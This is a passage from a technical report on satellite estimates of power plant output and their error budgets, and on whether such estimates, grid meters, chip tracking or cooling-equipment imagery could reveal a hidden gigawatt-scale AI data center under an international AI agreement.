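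Climate TRACE's summary of its testing can give a similar impression. Lancellotti and colleagues list 85% of power sector emissions as subject to validation against on-site measurements. That appears to be the share from all electricity generation, which produced 17.6% of global emissions in 2024, out of 20.7% for the whole power sector. But the measurements come only from the US, Europe, Australia and India. The 85% must therefore include plants in countries where Climate TRACE had no measurements, as well as plants whose emissions it estimated from national averages.

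### Coverage since the audit

Gurney and colleagues concluded that Climate TRACE should either extend its use of images to all plants or find alternatives that don't rely on national averages. Climate TRACE has made some progress on the first. In the 2024 study, the plume models covered 1,042 plants in 41 countries, or 3% of plants and 32% of the CO2 from combustion plants. The share of CO2 has since risen to 43%, partly because the models now cover towers with fans. Climate TRACE still uses national averages for the other plants, and Lancellotti and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the estimates more uncertain.

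Climate TRACE has also expanded its list of plants. It added 245 power plants when it released its data for October 2025, and a month later it added 1,888 biomass plants from a Global Energy Monitor list. A more complete list makes analysts less likely to overlook a plant, but it doesn't reduce the dependence on official totals, because a newly added plant without a usable plume still needs a capacity factor from another source.

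### If the training data disappeared

The plume models need hourly generation data for individual plants, which few governments publish. Climate TRACE matched such data to plants in 23 countries. A change in US or EU publication policy could therefore weaken estimates for the rest of the world.

The US government was still publishing power plant data in mid-2026. Catalyst Cooperative's *PUDL Release Notes* (2026) describes a July update to a free database of US energy data, which added EIA's monthly plant records through May. An August update added another EPA dataset and extended the EIA records to Puerto Rico. The EIA records describe each plant's equipment and capacity. The plume models are trained on hourly figures from EPA, which collects them under a program created by the Clean Air Act. Ending that program would probably require changing the law, but the agency could publish the figures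 later or in less detail.

The two kinds of plume model depend most on data from different regions. Of the 99 plants used to train the stack models, 74 are in the US and 25 in Europe, so the models would lose three-quarters of their training plants without American data. The tower models were trained on 74 plants, with 45 in Europe, 22 in the US and 7 in Australia, and would lose about 60% of them without European data. Climate TRACE would also have trouble measuring its errors without data from the US and Europe, which have 170 of the 236 plants in its annual test.

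If reporting stopped, existing models would still work at first. They would become less reliable as more solar power changed the hours at which coal plants run, because nobody could retrain them on recent output. New satellites would be a harder problem because each satellite needs its own models, and archived generation data can't train a model for a satellite launched after reporting stopped.

Data from other countries could replace some of what was lost. Türkiye and Taiwan publish generation figures frequently enough for training, but Climate TRACE hadn't checked them thoroughly enough to use them in the 2024 models. Türkiye's figures would be especially valuable because the models did very badly on the stack plants there.

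The training set may shrink even if governments keep publishing data, because the models learn from large coal plants and the US and Europe have been closing them.

Methods that measure gases directly also rely on American and European reports for calibration. Gauld and colleagues scaled their estimates to stack readings, Cusworth and colleagues used stack readings to set their plume thresholds, and Kuhlmann and colleagues needed reported emissions to choose their chemical corrections. Without such records, satellites would still detect plumes, but analysts would have much less evidence of how accurate their estimates were.

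## The error on a country's total

Shared errors may go unnoticed at a single plant, where random errors are usually larger, but they become the main problem when an analyst adds up the estimates for all the plants in a country.

### How plant errors add

Suppose that each plant's estimate has an independent error of typical size σ, plus a shared error equal to a fraction s of the plant's output. Independent errors partly cancel, so their squares add up rather than the errors themselves, while shared errors add directly. For N plants that generate G in total,

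error on the total = √[N × σ² + (s × G)²]

The independent part of the error, σ × √N, grows with the square root of the number of plants, while the shared part, s × G, grows in proportion to total generation.

Suppose a country's 1,000 fossil-fuel plants generate 5,000 TWh a year, roughly as much as China's coal fleet. With the plume models' RMSE of 1.75 TWh per plant, the independent part of the error is 1.75 × √1,000, or 55 TWh. That equals 6.3 GW of constant output, but only 1.1% of the total. For the shared part, a reasonable starting point is 5.8%, the gap that Gurney and colleagues found between two totals for the same 65 American plants. That is 290 TWh, or 33 GW, for this country. The two parts combine to 295 TWh, or 34 GW, so eliminating the independent errors would reduce the combined error by only about 5 TWh.

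If each plant generates 5 TWh, the shared error exceeds the independent error once a country has about 36 plants. A smaller country with 200 plants generating 1,000 TWh in total would have an independent error of 25 TWh (2.8 GW) and a shared error of 58 TWh (6.6 GW).

The 5.8% is uncertain. Individual estimates in that comparison varied by about 46%, so chance alone would typically put the total for 65 plants off by 46% ÷ √65, which is about the same size. The gap was similar in all three years, but a plant's error tends to persist from year to year, so they aren't independent tests. The true shared error for American plants could be close to zero or above 10%.

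The test results in *Estimating Carbon Dioxide Emissions from Power Plant Water Vapor Plumes* give a better idea of how errors add up in practice. Multiplying each group's average error by its number of plants gives the approximate error on the group's annual total. The table compares this error with the one expected if the plants' errors were independent and averaged zero.

| Plants tested | Number | Expected error if independent (TWh) | Actual error (TWh) |
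|---|---|---|---|
| US, first test | 78 | 15 | +5 |
| Europe, first test | 59 | 11 | +21 |
| Europe, outside training set | 27 | 7 | −15 |
| India | 50 | 15 | −69 |
| Türkiye | 8 | 6 | −8 |

In the US, the errors canceled out even more than expected. In India, they added up to more than four times the expected amount, equivalent to 7.9 GW from only 50 plants. An estimate of the error on India's total based only on the US results would have been far too low.

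### Unequal plants and weak correlations

The formula doesn't require errors to follow a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, because the variances of independent errors add up whatever their distribution, as long as they are finite. The sum of 1,000 such errors also comes close to a bell curve. If a few plants have enormous errors, though, a test on 50 plants may include none of them and make σ look too small. Lopsided errors are a bigger problem, because if most estimates are too low, the average error isn't zero and behaves like a shared error.

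Plant size matters because large plants contribute most to the sum of squared errors. If 200 large plants supply half of the 5,000 TWh and 800 smaller ones supply the rest, each with an error of 35% of its output, the independent part of the error is 69 TWh, compared with 55 TWh for 1,000 equal plants with the same percentage error. An RMSE already reflects the mix of sizes in the test group, so a correction for plant size is necessary only when the country's mix is different.

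The formula also treats every error as either fully independent or fully shared, but many are in between. Plants in one province may burn similar coal, for example, or share the same weather. If r is the average correlation between the errors at any two plants, then

error on the total = σ × √N × √[1 + (N − 1) × r]

With 1,000 plants and a correlation of 0.01, the error rises from 55 to 183 TWh, or 21 GW. In a test on 50 plants, the same correlation would raise the error on the group's total by only 22%, which an analyst could easily miss. A small validation study can therefore measure the error at a typical plant quite well but provide little information about the error on a national total.

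### Where shared errors come from

Each method has its own shared errors, and calibration can reduce some of them.

| Source | Effect on the total | Can calibration reduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plume models favor the training average | Too low where plants run hard | Yes, with reported output from some local plants |
| Images come only from mid-morning | Depends on the daily pattern of output | Partly, with round-the-clock data from a similar grid |
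| NO2 columns and plume chemistry | Often too low | Yes, with stack monitors at similar plants |
| Wind speeds in weather models | Too high if the model's winds are too strong | Yes, with independent wind measurements |
| Emission factors | Depends on fuel, efficiency and exhaust treatment | Only with local fuel or stack data |
| Listed capacities | Too low if the lists understate them | No, the analyst needs better records or images |
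| Curtailment of wind and solar | Too high | Only with grid operators' records |

An analyst can mostly avoid confusing net with gross generation by converting both figures to the same basis.

Calibration also leaves some error. Suppose an analyst calibrates a method at seven plants and finds that the necessary correction varies by 10% from plant to plant. The average correction is then uncertain by about 4% (10% ÷ √7). The analyst applies this correction to every plant in the country, so the 4% is a shared error. Reducing it to 0.2% would take 2,500 calibration plants, all of which would have to resemble the plants in the country being studied.

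### Missing plants and plants without exhaust

Unlisted plants always make the total too low. If they would add 2% to the 5,000 TWh, the estimate misses 100 TWh, or an average of 11 GW over the year. An analyst can add an allowance for them, based on how many plants earlier editions of a list missed. But the allowance is partly a guess, and studying the listed plants more closely won't improve it.

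The analyst also has to add generation from plants without exhaust. Fossil fuels supplied 57% of the world's electricity in 2025, according to Ember. If the example country had the world's mix, its total would be about 8,770 TWh, including 2,720 TWh from hydro, wind and solar and 780 TWh from nuclear plants. The budget below assumes a shared error of 10% for hydro, wind and solar. That figure is optimistic, since satellite-based estimates of the world's capacity differed from official figures by about 40% for solar and 20% for onshore wind. The budget also assumes an error of 5% for nuclear, about what an analyst would get by treating every running reactor as if it were at full power.

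| Part of the total | Typical error (TWh) | As constant output (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil plants, independent errors | 55 | 6.3 |
| Fossil plants, shared error of 5.8% | 290 | 33 |
| Hydro, wind and solar, shared error of 10% | 272 | 31 |
| Nuclear, shared error of 5% | 39 | 4.5 |
| Unlisted plants, after an allowance | 50 | 5.7 |
| Combined | 406 | 46 |

The combined error is 4.6% of the total. It is smaller than the sum of the rows because it is calculated as if the five errors were independent. If the two largest were in the same direction, the combined error would be about 570 TWh, or 65 GW.

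### Combining methods

Using two methods reduces the error only if they tend to be wrong in different ways. If each has a shared error of s, and r is now the correlation between the two methods' errors, then

error of the average = s × √[(1 + r) ÷ 2]

Averaging two methods that each have a 6% error reduces the error to 4.2% if their errors are uncorrelated and 5.2% if the correlation is 0.5, but leaves it at 6% if they are perfectly correlated. Adding a much less accurate method helps little, even when its errors are independent. Combining a method that has a 6% error with one that has a 20% error reduces the error only to 5.7%, even with the best possible weights.

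Estimates from NO2 and CO2 are not fully independent, because both depend on wind speed. If a weather model's winds are 5% too strong across a country, the CO2 estimates will be 5% too high. In the earlier example of a plume 15 kilometers from its source, the NO2 estimate will be about 3% too high. Using NO2 images to outline faint CO2 plumes also makes the CO2 estimates depend partly on the NO2 data.

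Vapor plumes and CO2 are a better pair to compare, because only the plume method depends on the plant's capacity and only the CO2 method depends on an emission factor. If a government understated the capacity of its plants, the plume total would fall but the CO2 total would not, and the gap could reveal the understatement. So far, few plants have enough usable CO2 measurements for this comparison.

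*Using NO2 satellite observations to constrain ffCO2* (Schooling, Palmer and Feng, 2025) presents early work on an inversion that combines NO2 measurements from TROPOMI with CO2 measurements from OCO-2. An inversion simulates how gases travel through the atmosphere and adjusts the assumed emissions until the simulation matches the measurements. Including CO2 makes the result less dependent on assumed CO2-to-NOx ratios, but an error in the simulated winds would still affect the simulation of both gases.

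### Why changes are easier to measure than levels

A shared error that stays the same from year to year largely disappears when an analyst compares two years. Suppose the country's fossil generation rises from 5,000 to 5,050 TWh and the estimates are 5.8% too low in both years. The analyst gets 4,710 and 4,757 TWh. Each estimate is about 290 TWh too low, but the estimated increase of 47 TWh is only 3 TWh below the true increase of 50 TWh.

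The benefit depends on the error staying constant. If the error shrinks from 5.8% to 5.3%, perhaps because of a software update, the second estimate becomes 4,782 TWh and the increase appears to be 72 TWh. That overstates the real increase by 22 TWh, equivalent to an average output of 2.6 GW.

Independent errors cancel between years only if they persist at each plant. If every plant had a completely new error each year, the error on the change would be √2 × 55, or 78 TWh, which is larger than the 55 TWh independent error on a single year. If nine-tenths of the variance carried over, the error on the change would be 25 TWh. Adding the 22 TWh from the software update in quadrature gives 33 TWh, or 3.8 GW, about a ninth of the 34 GW error on the level.

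The plume models would do worse than this because they understate changes in output. A comparison between years also misses any load that was already running in the earlier year.

### China's missing coal, 1996 to 2002

Satellite data have contradicted a country's energy statistics at least once, and the government's later revisions moved toward the satellite result. In the late 1990s, China's official figures showed energy use falling. The statistics came in three versions: national totals, provincial figures, and a set from the International Energy Agency.

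In *Verification of energy consumption in China*, Akimoto, Ohara and colleagues compared three sets of energy statistics with measurements of NO2 over the North China Plain from GOME, an early European satellite instrument. Two analyses of the GOME data showed an average rise of about 50% in the NO2 column between 1996 and 2002. NOx emissions calculated from the provincial statistics rose by 25%, and those calculated from the International Energy Agency's rose by 15%. The national totals gave an even smaller increase.

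Akimoto and colleagues concluded that the gap between 25% and 50% could fall within the uncertainty of the comparison, but that the other two sets of statistics were too low even allowing for errors in the satellite data. They advised researchers not to use either set to estimate emissions in those years. Instrument drift seems an unlikely explanation, because Irie (2005), in *Evaluation of long-term tropospheric NO2 data obtained by GOME over East Asia*, compared GOME with another set of NO2 estimates and judged GOME's trends over industrial China valid.

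China then revised its national statistics after each of three economic censuses. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Variations of China’s emission estimates*, calculated CO2 emissions from each version using the same emission factors. The original national figures implied a 5.4% fall in emissions between 1996 and 2000. For the same period, the figures revised after the first census implied a fall of 0.2%, those after the second a rise of 6.3%, and those after the third a rise of 3.2%. Hong and colleagues attribute much of the revision to small coal mines that the original statistics had left out.

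The satellite data correctly showed the direction of the error but may have overstated its size. In *Multiannual changes of CO2 emissions in China*, Berezin, Konovalov and colleagues (2013) used NO2 trends to estimate that CO2 emissions grew by 3.7% to 8.3% a year between 1996 and 2001. International inventories at the time showed no growth. The inventory that Hong and colleagues used, based mostly on the provincial statistics, shows growth of 9.6% over those five years, or less than 2% a year. The range from Berezin and colleagues accounts for statistical uncertainty and for two sets of CO2-to-NOx ratios, but both sets could be wrong in the same direction.

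This test covered all fuel use, and the dispute was not mainly about electricity. The decline in the original figures was mostly in industrial coal, while fuel use in power plants and transport rose steadily. Those two sectors emit the most NOx for the fuel they burn, so NO2 could have risen even if industrial coal use had really fallen.

Official figures for power plants have also been much more consistent than those for industry. In 2012, CO2 emissions calculated from the different sets of statistics varied by 23.5% for industry but only 2.7% for power. The 2.7% is 90 million tonnes of CO2, or the emissions from about 100 TWh of coal-fired electricity (11 GW). That is a third of the 33 GW shared error in the earlier example, so satellite estimates with that error could not have shown which set was right. But as Hong and colleagues point out, close agreement between official datasets doesn't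 prove that they are accurate.

### China's lockdowns in 2020 and 2022

The pandemic allowed a faster test with a much better instrument, TROPOMI. Zheng, Geng and colleagues (2020), in *Satellite-based estimates of decline and rebound in China’s CO2 emissions*, started from a detailed inventory of Chinese emissions in 2019. They divided the country into cells roughly 50 to 60 kilometers across and compared TROPOMI's NO2 columns in each cell between 2019 and 2020. They used an atmospheric model to remove the effect of the weather and convert the remaining difference into a change in NOx emissions. They then divided the NOx among power plants, industry, homes and transport, and calculated CO2 using a separate ratio of CO2 to NOx for each.

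The division of NOx among sectors matters because their ratios of CO2 to NOx differ so much. In the 2019 inventory, power plants emitted 979 grams of CO2 per gram of NOx and transport emitted 141, so a gram of NOx from power plants corresponds to about seven times as much CO2 as a gram from transport. Zheng and colleagues corrected each sector's emissions using cells where that sector produced more than half of the NOx. The cells used for power plants contained only about a quarter of that sector's NOx.

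Zheng and colleagues estimated that China's CO2 emissions from January to April 2020 were 11.5% lower than a year earlier and that emissions had returned to their pre-lockdown level by April. During the Wuhan lockdown, from January 23 to April 7, emissions fell by 24.3% in industry and 5.0% in the power sector. They expected most systematic errors in the satellite data to cancel because they used only relative differences between the two years.

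The errors didn't cancel. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2023) repeated the analysis in *Satellite reveals a steep decline in China’s CO2 emissions in early 2022*, using an updated method and reprocessed NO2 data, and found a decline of only 2.4% for the same four months. The updated method gave a decline of 9.7% with the older NO2 data, so most of the revision came from the change in satellite data. A constant percentage error in each cell would have canceled, so the error in the older data must have changed between 2019 and 2020.

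The estimated fall in the power sector's emissions during the lockdown shrank from 5.0% to 1.3%, or from about 35 million tonnes of CO2 to 10 million. At 0.9 tonnes per megawatt-hour, the difference equals the output of about 15 GW of coal plants running throughout the lockdown. An analyst using the first estimate to check China's electricity accounts could have mistaken a data-processing error for a discrepancy of that size in the accounts.

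Tests of the individual steps had given little sign of the error in the total. Zheng and colleagues estimated the error of a single winter NO2 pixel at about 40% to 60%, but averaging reduces the random part of that error. Changing the rule for assigning cells to sectors changed the four-month total for CO2 emissions by less than 4%, and using a coarser atmospheric model changed the NOx estimate by at most 2.6%. Every version used the same NO2 data, so these tests couldn't reveal an error in those data.

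The figures used for comparison weren't settled either. Both teams compared their results with the same study of economic activity, but Zheng and colleagues quote its estimate of China's decline as 7.8% (range 3.6% to 12.9%), while Li and colleagues quote 2.6%. The study's figures may have changed between the two papers.

Tohjima, Patra and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of fossil-fuel CO2 plummet in China due to COVID-19*, checked the decline without a satellite by comparing short-term variations in CO2 and methane on Hateruma, a Japanese island downwind of China in winter and spring. The ratio of the CO2 variations to the methane variations had risen for two decades as China burned more fossil fuel. In early 2020 it dropped by 29 ± 11 and then by 16 ± 11, which confirms that emissions fell. A fault in TROPOMI's data can't affect this method, but its margins are too wide to detect a change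 of a few percent, and it can't separate power plants from other sources.

Li and colleagues estimated that China's CO2 emissions during the lockdowns of March and April 2022 were 15.0% below the 2019 level. Different assumptions about pollution controls gave declines of 13.5% to 15.9%. CO2 measurements at stations downwind of China changed in broadly the same way. The estimate for the power sector was 8.2% below 2019, while official figures show thermal generation in April 2022 down 11.8% from April 2021. These two percentages have different baselines, so their rough agreement only weakly supports the estimate.

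Even the power-sector figures are estimates of CO2, not electricity, and they depend on official data. Both teams used government statistics on monthly electricity generation to make their initial estimates, which they then corrected with satellite measurements of NO2. In Guangxi, where drought cut hydroelectric output in early 2020, Zheng and colleagues estimated that April CO2 emissions were 29% higher than a year earlier, close to the reported 30% rise in thermal generation. Some of that agreement may come from the reported figures rather than the satellite data.

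### Inversions for whole countries

*National CO2 budgets (2015–2020) inferred from atmospheric CO2 observations* (2023) later extended inversions to more than 100 countries, using OCO-2 data and a group of atmospheric models to estimate net emissions. Net emissions combine fossil fuel emissions with the CO2 that forests, soils and other ecosystems release or absorb. If a country's fossil fuel emissions rise by 50 million tonnes of CO2 in a year when its forests absorb 50 million tonnes more, the net figure doesn't change. Coal plants emitting 0.9 tonnes per megawatt-hour would release that much CO2 while generating 56 TWh, or more than 6 GW of constant output.

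Measuring NO2 avoids much of this problem because it helps distinguish combustion from most natural CO2 exchange. *Inferring European Fossil Fuel CO2 Emissions using TROPOMI NO2 Data* (Schooling, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses NO2 to estimate Europe's CO2 emissions from all fossil fuels. Like the studies of China, it converts NOx to CO2 with ratios for each sector, so an error in dividing emissions between power plants and vehicles would affect the CO2 estimate.

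## Whether a hidden gigawatt would show

A country that secretly powers a large data center generates electricity that no declared user consumes. An analyst can look for that electricity by subtracting all declared uses from the satellite estimate of generation.

### The electricity balance

The test is a simple subtraction:

unexplained electricity = estimated generation − declared consumption − grid losses − plants' own use − net exports

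Suppose a country's plants generate 100 GW on average. The government declares 85 GW of consumption, 7 GW of grid losses, 5 GW that the plants use themselves and 2 GW of net exports. That leaves 1 GW unaccounted for.

The result depends on several figures that satellites can't measure. If the grid really loses 8 GW, there is no hidden load. An analyst can check exports because neighboring countries meter their side, but the figures for losses and plants' own use come mainly from the country's own operators. A government could hide the data center just by reporting higher losses.

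Some real gaps have nothing to do with AI. Parshall describes cannabis growers in British Columbia who were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s, an average of 97 MW. Parshall also cites a 2026 news report in which Russia's Energy Ministry put illegal cryptocurrency mining in the North Caucasus at 300 MW.

The test fails if a government declares the total truthfully and lies only about who used the electricity. If it lists the data center's gigawatt under aluminum smelting, the declared total still matches actual generation, so even a perfect estimate of generation would not expose the lie. Smelters are a good disguise because they also draw a large, steady load. Cryptocurrency mines are another, and Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 American mining sites with a combined capacity of about 10 GW, some as large as 500 MW.

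Hiding a gigawatt behind a genuine factory's meter would be much harder. Parshall assumes that a hidden load needs a host whose average load is at least five times larger, because it would be noticeable in a smaller host's bills. A 1 GW data center would need a 5 GW host, and only about fifty American industrial sites average 150 MW or more. Hiding a load this large therefore requires mislabeling it in the accounts, which is much easier for a government than for a private company.

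### How large a gap has to be

Estimates are never exact, so an analyst will find some gap even in an honest country and must decide how large a gap is suspicious. A reasonable standard is to raise a false alarm in 5% of honest cases and catch a hidden load 90% of the time.

If the errors follow a bell curve, setting the alarm level at 1.64 standard errors keeps false alarms to 5%. (The standard error is the typical size of the error in the unexplained amount.) A hidden load exactly that large would trigger the alarm only half the time, because random error would push the estimate below the line as often as above it. To trigger the alarm 90% of the time, the load has to be another 1.28 standard errors larger:

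smallest detectable load = (1.64 + 1.28) × standard error ≈ 2.9 × standard error

The table applies this to the errors calculated in the previous section for a country with 1,000 fossil-fuel plants, assuming the declared figures for losses, own use and exports are exact.

| Errors included | Standard error (GW) | Smallest detectable load (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors at fossil plants only | 6.3 | 18 |
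| Fossil plants, with a shared error of 5.8% | 34 | 100 |
| All generation | 46 | 135 |
| Change in fossil generation between two years | 3.8 | 11 |

Even if calibration removed every shared error, the analyst could reliably detect a hidden load only if it were about 18 GW or larger. Comparing two years could reveal a somewhat smaller load, but only under the favorable assumptions behind the 3.8 GW figure and if the data center started up between those years.

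With a standard error of 46 GW, a hidden gigawatt would raise the chance of an alarm from 5% to about 5.2%. Even if the analyst accepted false alarms in 20% of cases where nothing was hidden, and aimed to catch only half of the hidden loads, the smallest detectable load would still be 39 GW.

### Large and small countries

A hidden gigawatt is easier to detect in a small power system. The table shows how accurate the estimate of total generation would have to be to detect one, again assuming that all other figures are exact.

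| Power system | Average generation (GW) | 1 GW as a share | Standard error needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example country, roughly China-sized | 1,001 | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| Russia, 2025 | 136 | 0.7% | 0.25% |
| Brazil, 2025 | 86 | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| A small system | 3 | 33% | 11% |

The first row is the previous section's example, in which fossil-fuel plants generate about as much as China's coal fleet. Russia's figure comes from the 1,194 TWh the country reported. Brazil's comes from Ember's figures, in which wind and solar produced 207 TWh, or 27.5% of the total.

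The error for the example country was 4.6% of its total generation. The same percentage error in Russia would be 6.3 GW, so the smallest detectable load would be about 18 GW, or more than an eighth of Russia's total generation.

The test comes close to working only in the small system. A 3 GW system generates 26 TWh a year, slightly less than the Bełchatów plant alone in the earlier example. Suppose it has ten equal plants and the analyst's estimate for each is typically off by 35%. With so few plants, the errors don't cancel much, and the independent part of the error is 0.33 GW. A shared error of 5.8% adds 0.17 GW, which brings the combined error to 0.38 GW and the smallest detectable load to 1.1 GW.

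This example assumes that all ten plants burn fuel and produce usable plumes. If half the electricity came from dams, the error would probably be much larger. Apart from the plumes, a country this small would have trouble hiding the project because it would have to build a lot of new capacity or cut off a third of its existing users.

### Searching plant by plant

An analyst could instead compare each plant's estimated output with its declared output. This avoids adding up errors across the country, but it requires declarations for individual plants, which most countries don't publish. An international agreement could require them.

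The plume models' error of 1.75 TWh a year equals 0.2 GW of constant output. For one plant chosen in advance, perhaps because of a tip, the smallest detectable excess is therefore about 0.6 GW.

Searching many plants requires a stricter alarm level. If an analyst tested 1,000 plants with no hidden output, using a 5% false-alarm rate for each, about 50 would be falsely flagged. To keep the chance of any false alarm among the 1,000 at 5%, the rate per plant has to be about 0.005%. That puts the alarm level at 3.9 standard errors, or 0.78 GW, and the smallest detectable excess at about 1 GW.

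These thresholds are probably too low for plants that could secretly supply an extra gigawatt. Such a plant needs that much unused capacity, so it has to be large, and estimates for large plants have larger errors. At Bełchatów, the typical error of a European plume estimate would be 0.6 GW. The smallest detectable excess would then be 1.8 GW if the analyst were checking only that plant, and about 3 GW in a search of 1,000 plants with errors that large.

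When the models underestimate output, a hidden excess must be larger still to be detected. In India, the plume models underestimated output by an average of 0.16 GW per plant. With that shortfall, an excess of 1 GW would look like 0.84 GW, which is only just above the alarm level, and the analyst would miss it more than a third of the time.

The bigger problem is that a data center connected to the grid draws power from many plants. If 1,000 plants share the extra gigawatt equally, each produces 1 MW more, but the error in each plant's estimate is 200 MW. In practice, grid operators would raise output mainly at plants with spare capacity, but that doesn't help much. Suppose 20 plants supply the load, at 50 MW each. If their errors are independent, the combined error is about 0.9 GW, so the smallest detectable increase is 2.6 GW. The analyst would also have to know which 20 plants to add up.

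### A data center with its own power plant

If a data center runs on a dedicated plant, the whole gigawatt is generated in one place. If the country hasn't declared the plant, the analyst needs only good evidence that it is running, not an accurate estimate of its output. How easy that evidence is to get depends on the fuel and the exhaust treatment.

| Source of 1 GW | Most useful signals | Main difficulty |
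|---|---|---|
| Coal with wet cooling towers | Vapor plume and CO2, often NO2 | Cloud, and too few good CO2 measurements |
| Gas turbines without SCR | NO2, from roughly 930 kg of NOx an hour | Nearby cities and other sources |
| Gas turbines with SCR | CO2, but very faint | Only about 47 kg of NOx an hour |
| Nuclear reactor | Warm water or a cooling tower plume | Power level is hard to measure |
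| Hydroelectric dam | Reservoir level and river flow | Water that bypasses the turbines |
| Solar panels with batteries | About 26 square kilometers of panels | Looks like any other solar farm |

Researchers have detected an AI data center's power supply from its exhaust only at Colossus 2, where the gas turbines had no SCR. Gauld and colleagues report a random error of 213 kilograms of NOx an hour for a two-week average. By the same standard as before, the smallest emission rate they could reliably detect in two weeks is about 620 kilograms an hour, which is what roughly 670 MW of turbines without SCR would emit. Averaging over a longer period could reveal a smaller plant.

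With SCR on every turbine, even a much larger site could escape detection. Gauld and colleagues note that data centers approaching 5 GW are already under development. At the rate in the table, a 5 GW plant with SCR would emit about 235 kilograms an hour, still below TROPOMI's usual detection limit.

A country could also put the data center inside an existing power plant, so the electricity never reaches the grid. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists this as a way to evade energy monitoring. The operator could declare the electricity as the plant's own use or report less output. The plant's exhaust would still reflect all the fuel it burned, so the test for one chosen plant would apply, with its large error at a plant the size of Bełchatów.

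Satellite estimates can add the most for dedicated plants, because grid monitoring doesn't cover them. Parshall leaves off-grid power for future work. Koopmanschap and Barten consider off-grid generation a fairly easy way to escape power monitoring at any scale. They warn that policies encouraging data centers to supply their own electricity could make such plants common enough that a new one no longer looks suspicious.

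### Energy monitoring in proposals for AI agreements

Most proposals for verifying AI agreements include energy monitoring, but this generally means measuring the electricity a site or grid uses, not estimating what power plants generate.

Wasil and colleagues count energy monitoring as one of the "national technical means", which a country can use without the other side's permission. They suggest obtaining grid data through espionage or using devices to measure activity on the grid. If inspectors knew how much energy reached a data center, they could estimate how much computing it did. As a precedent, Wasil and colleagues cite economists who compared China's reported growth with its energy use and suspected that the growth was exaggerated. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that coarse measurements may catch only large violations, but they don't say how large.

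*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that power lines to large electricity users, such as aluminum smelters, are visible even in public satellite images. The draft considers it unlikely that any large data center currently runs on buried transmission lines. It suggests that inspectors might visit every aluminum smelter to check that none has been secretly converted into a data center. This would address mislabeled loads, which an estimate of generation can't reveal. The draft also expects countries to share electricity data more readily than most other intelligence.

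Grid meters can detect much smaller loads than satellites can. Parshall calculates that a group of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, with cooling, draws about 26 kilowatts. He finds that trusted data from the grid and customer meters can often reveal a group that small. A gigawatt is nearly 40,000 times as much. In tests at Caltech, two meters on either side of a transformer agreed to within about 0.02% of the load, while the satellite estimate for the example country had an error of 4.6%.

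The approach has also worked in practice. BC Hydro, the utility in British Columbia, compared readings from about 9,000 devices on its grid with customers' meters to find cannabis growers who were stealing electricity, and it eventually cut annual theft by more than 80%. A foreign inspector could not trust the meters as BC Hydro could, because the government under suspicion would control them.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) shows that a power meter inside a data center can detect some kinds of AI training hidden within a declared workload of answering users' requests. Because the meter has to be installed on site, this only helps inspectors check data centers they already know about.

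Other proposals rely less on finding buildings. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six main layers of verification, including security features in chips, sensors attached to the chips and protection for whistleblowers. They list satellite images among several less robust supplements. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that detecting rogue data centers appears difficult and recommends tracking AI chips instead.

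Chip records can also help set an upper limit on the size of a hidden site. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data linking 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner. They expect investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. If those were all H100s in one place, they would need about 1.3 GW. Chip tracking alone therefore can't yet rule out a hidden gigawatt, but it gives a much tighter limit than the electricity balance of any large country.

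### Looking at the data center itself

A 1 GW data center is also very large. It turns nearly all its electricity into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually stands outside the building or on its roof. An analyst who finds that equipment can estimate the load from it, without knowing anything about the rest of the country's electricity.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers do this. They identify the type of cooling equipment in high-resolution images, count the units and measure features such as the number and diameter of the fans. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, gives the capacity of each unit. They then calculate

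computing power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

total power = computing power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the site's total power capacity divided by the power capacity of its computing equipment. Epoch AI usually assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others.

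One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimates a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly what the building's permit implies. If the cooling overhead is 1.1, the building would have about 191 MW of computing power and 230 MW in total.

Most estimates are less exact. Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates of computing power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site estimated at 1 GW, that means a range of about 0.7 to 1.4 GW. This error is large for a single site but much smaller than the 46 GW error on the example country's generation, because the error in direct observation grows with the size of the data center rather than the size of the country.

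The method can produce large errors if an analyst misidentifies the equipment. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The model doesn't work on Amazon's standard data centers, each of which can hold tens of thousands of AI chips, because they have no obvious cooling fans outside.

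The cooling equipment also shows only how much power a site could use. Epoch AI puts the combined capacity of the 99 data centers it covers at 20.4 GW, but such sites typically average 60% to 80% of their capacity. A data center built for 1 GW would use 5.3 to 7.0 TWh a year, instead of the 8.76 TWh it would use at full capacity. This makes it even harder to find in a national balance.

### Finding a site nobody has declared

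Measuring a known data center is easier than finding an unknown one. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity as of December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Coverage has grown from the 15% that 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reported for November 2025, but Epoch AI finds many sites through news stories, company announcements and permits. For example, it located Amazon's data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, after reading that they were there. A government hiding a data center wouldn't publish that information.

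Researchers disagree about how well satellite images work without national reports. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centers above 10 MW if nobody is trying to hide them. A 10 MW site fits in about 2,000 square meters, and only 3% of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a small building with a row of cooling towers stands out. They also cite an image classifier that recognized every data center above 10 MW in its test sample.

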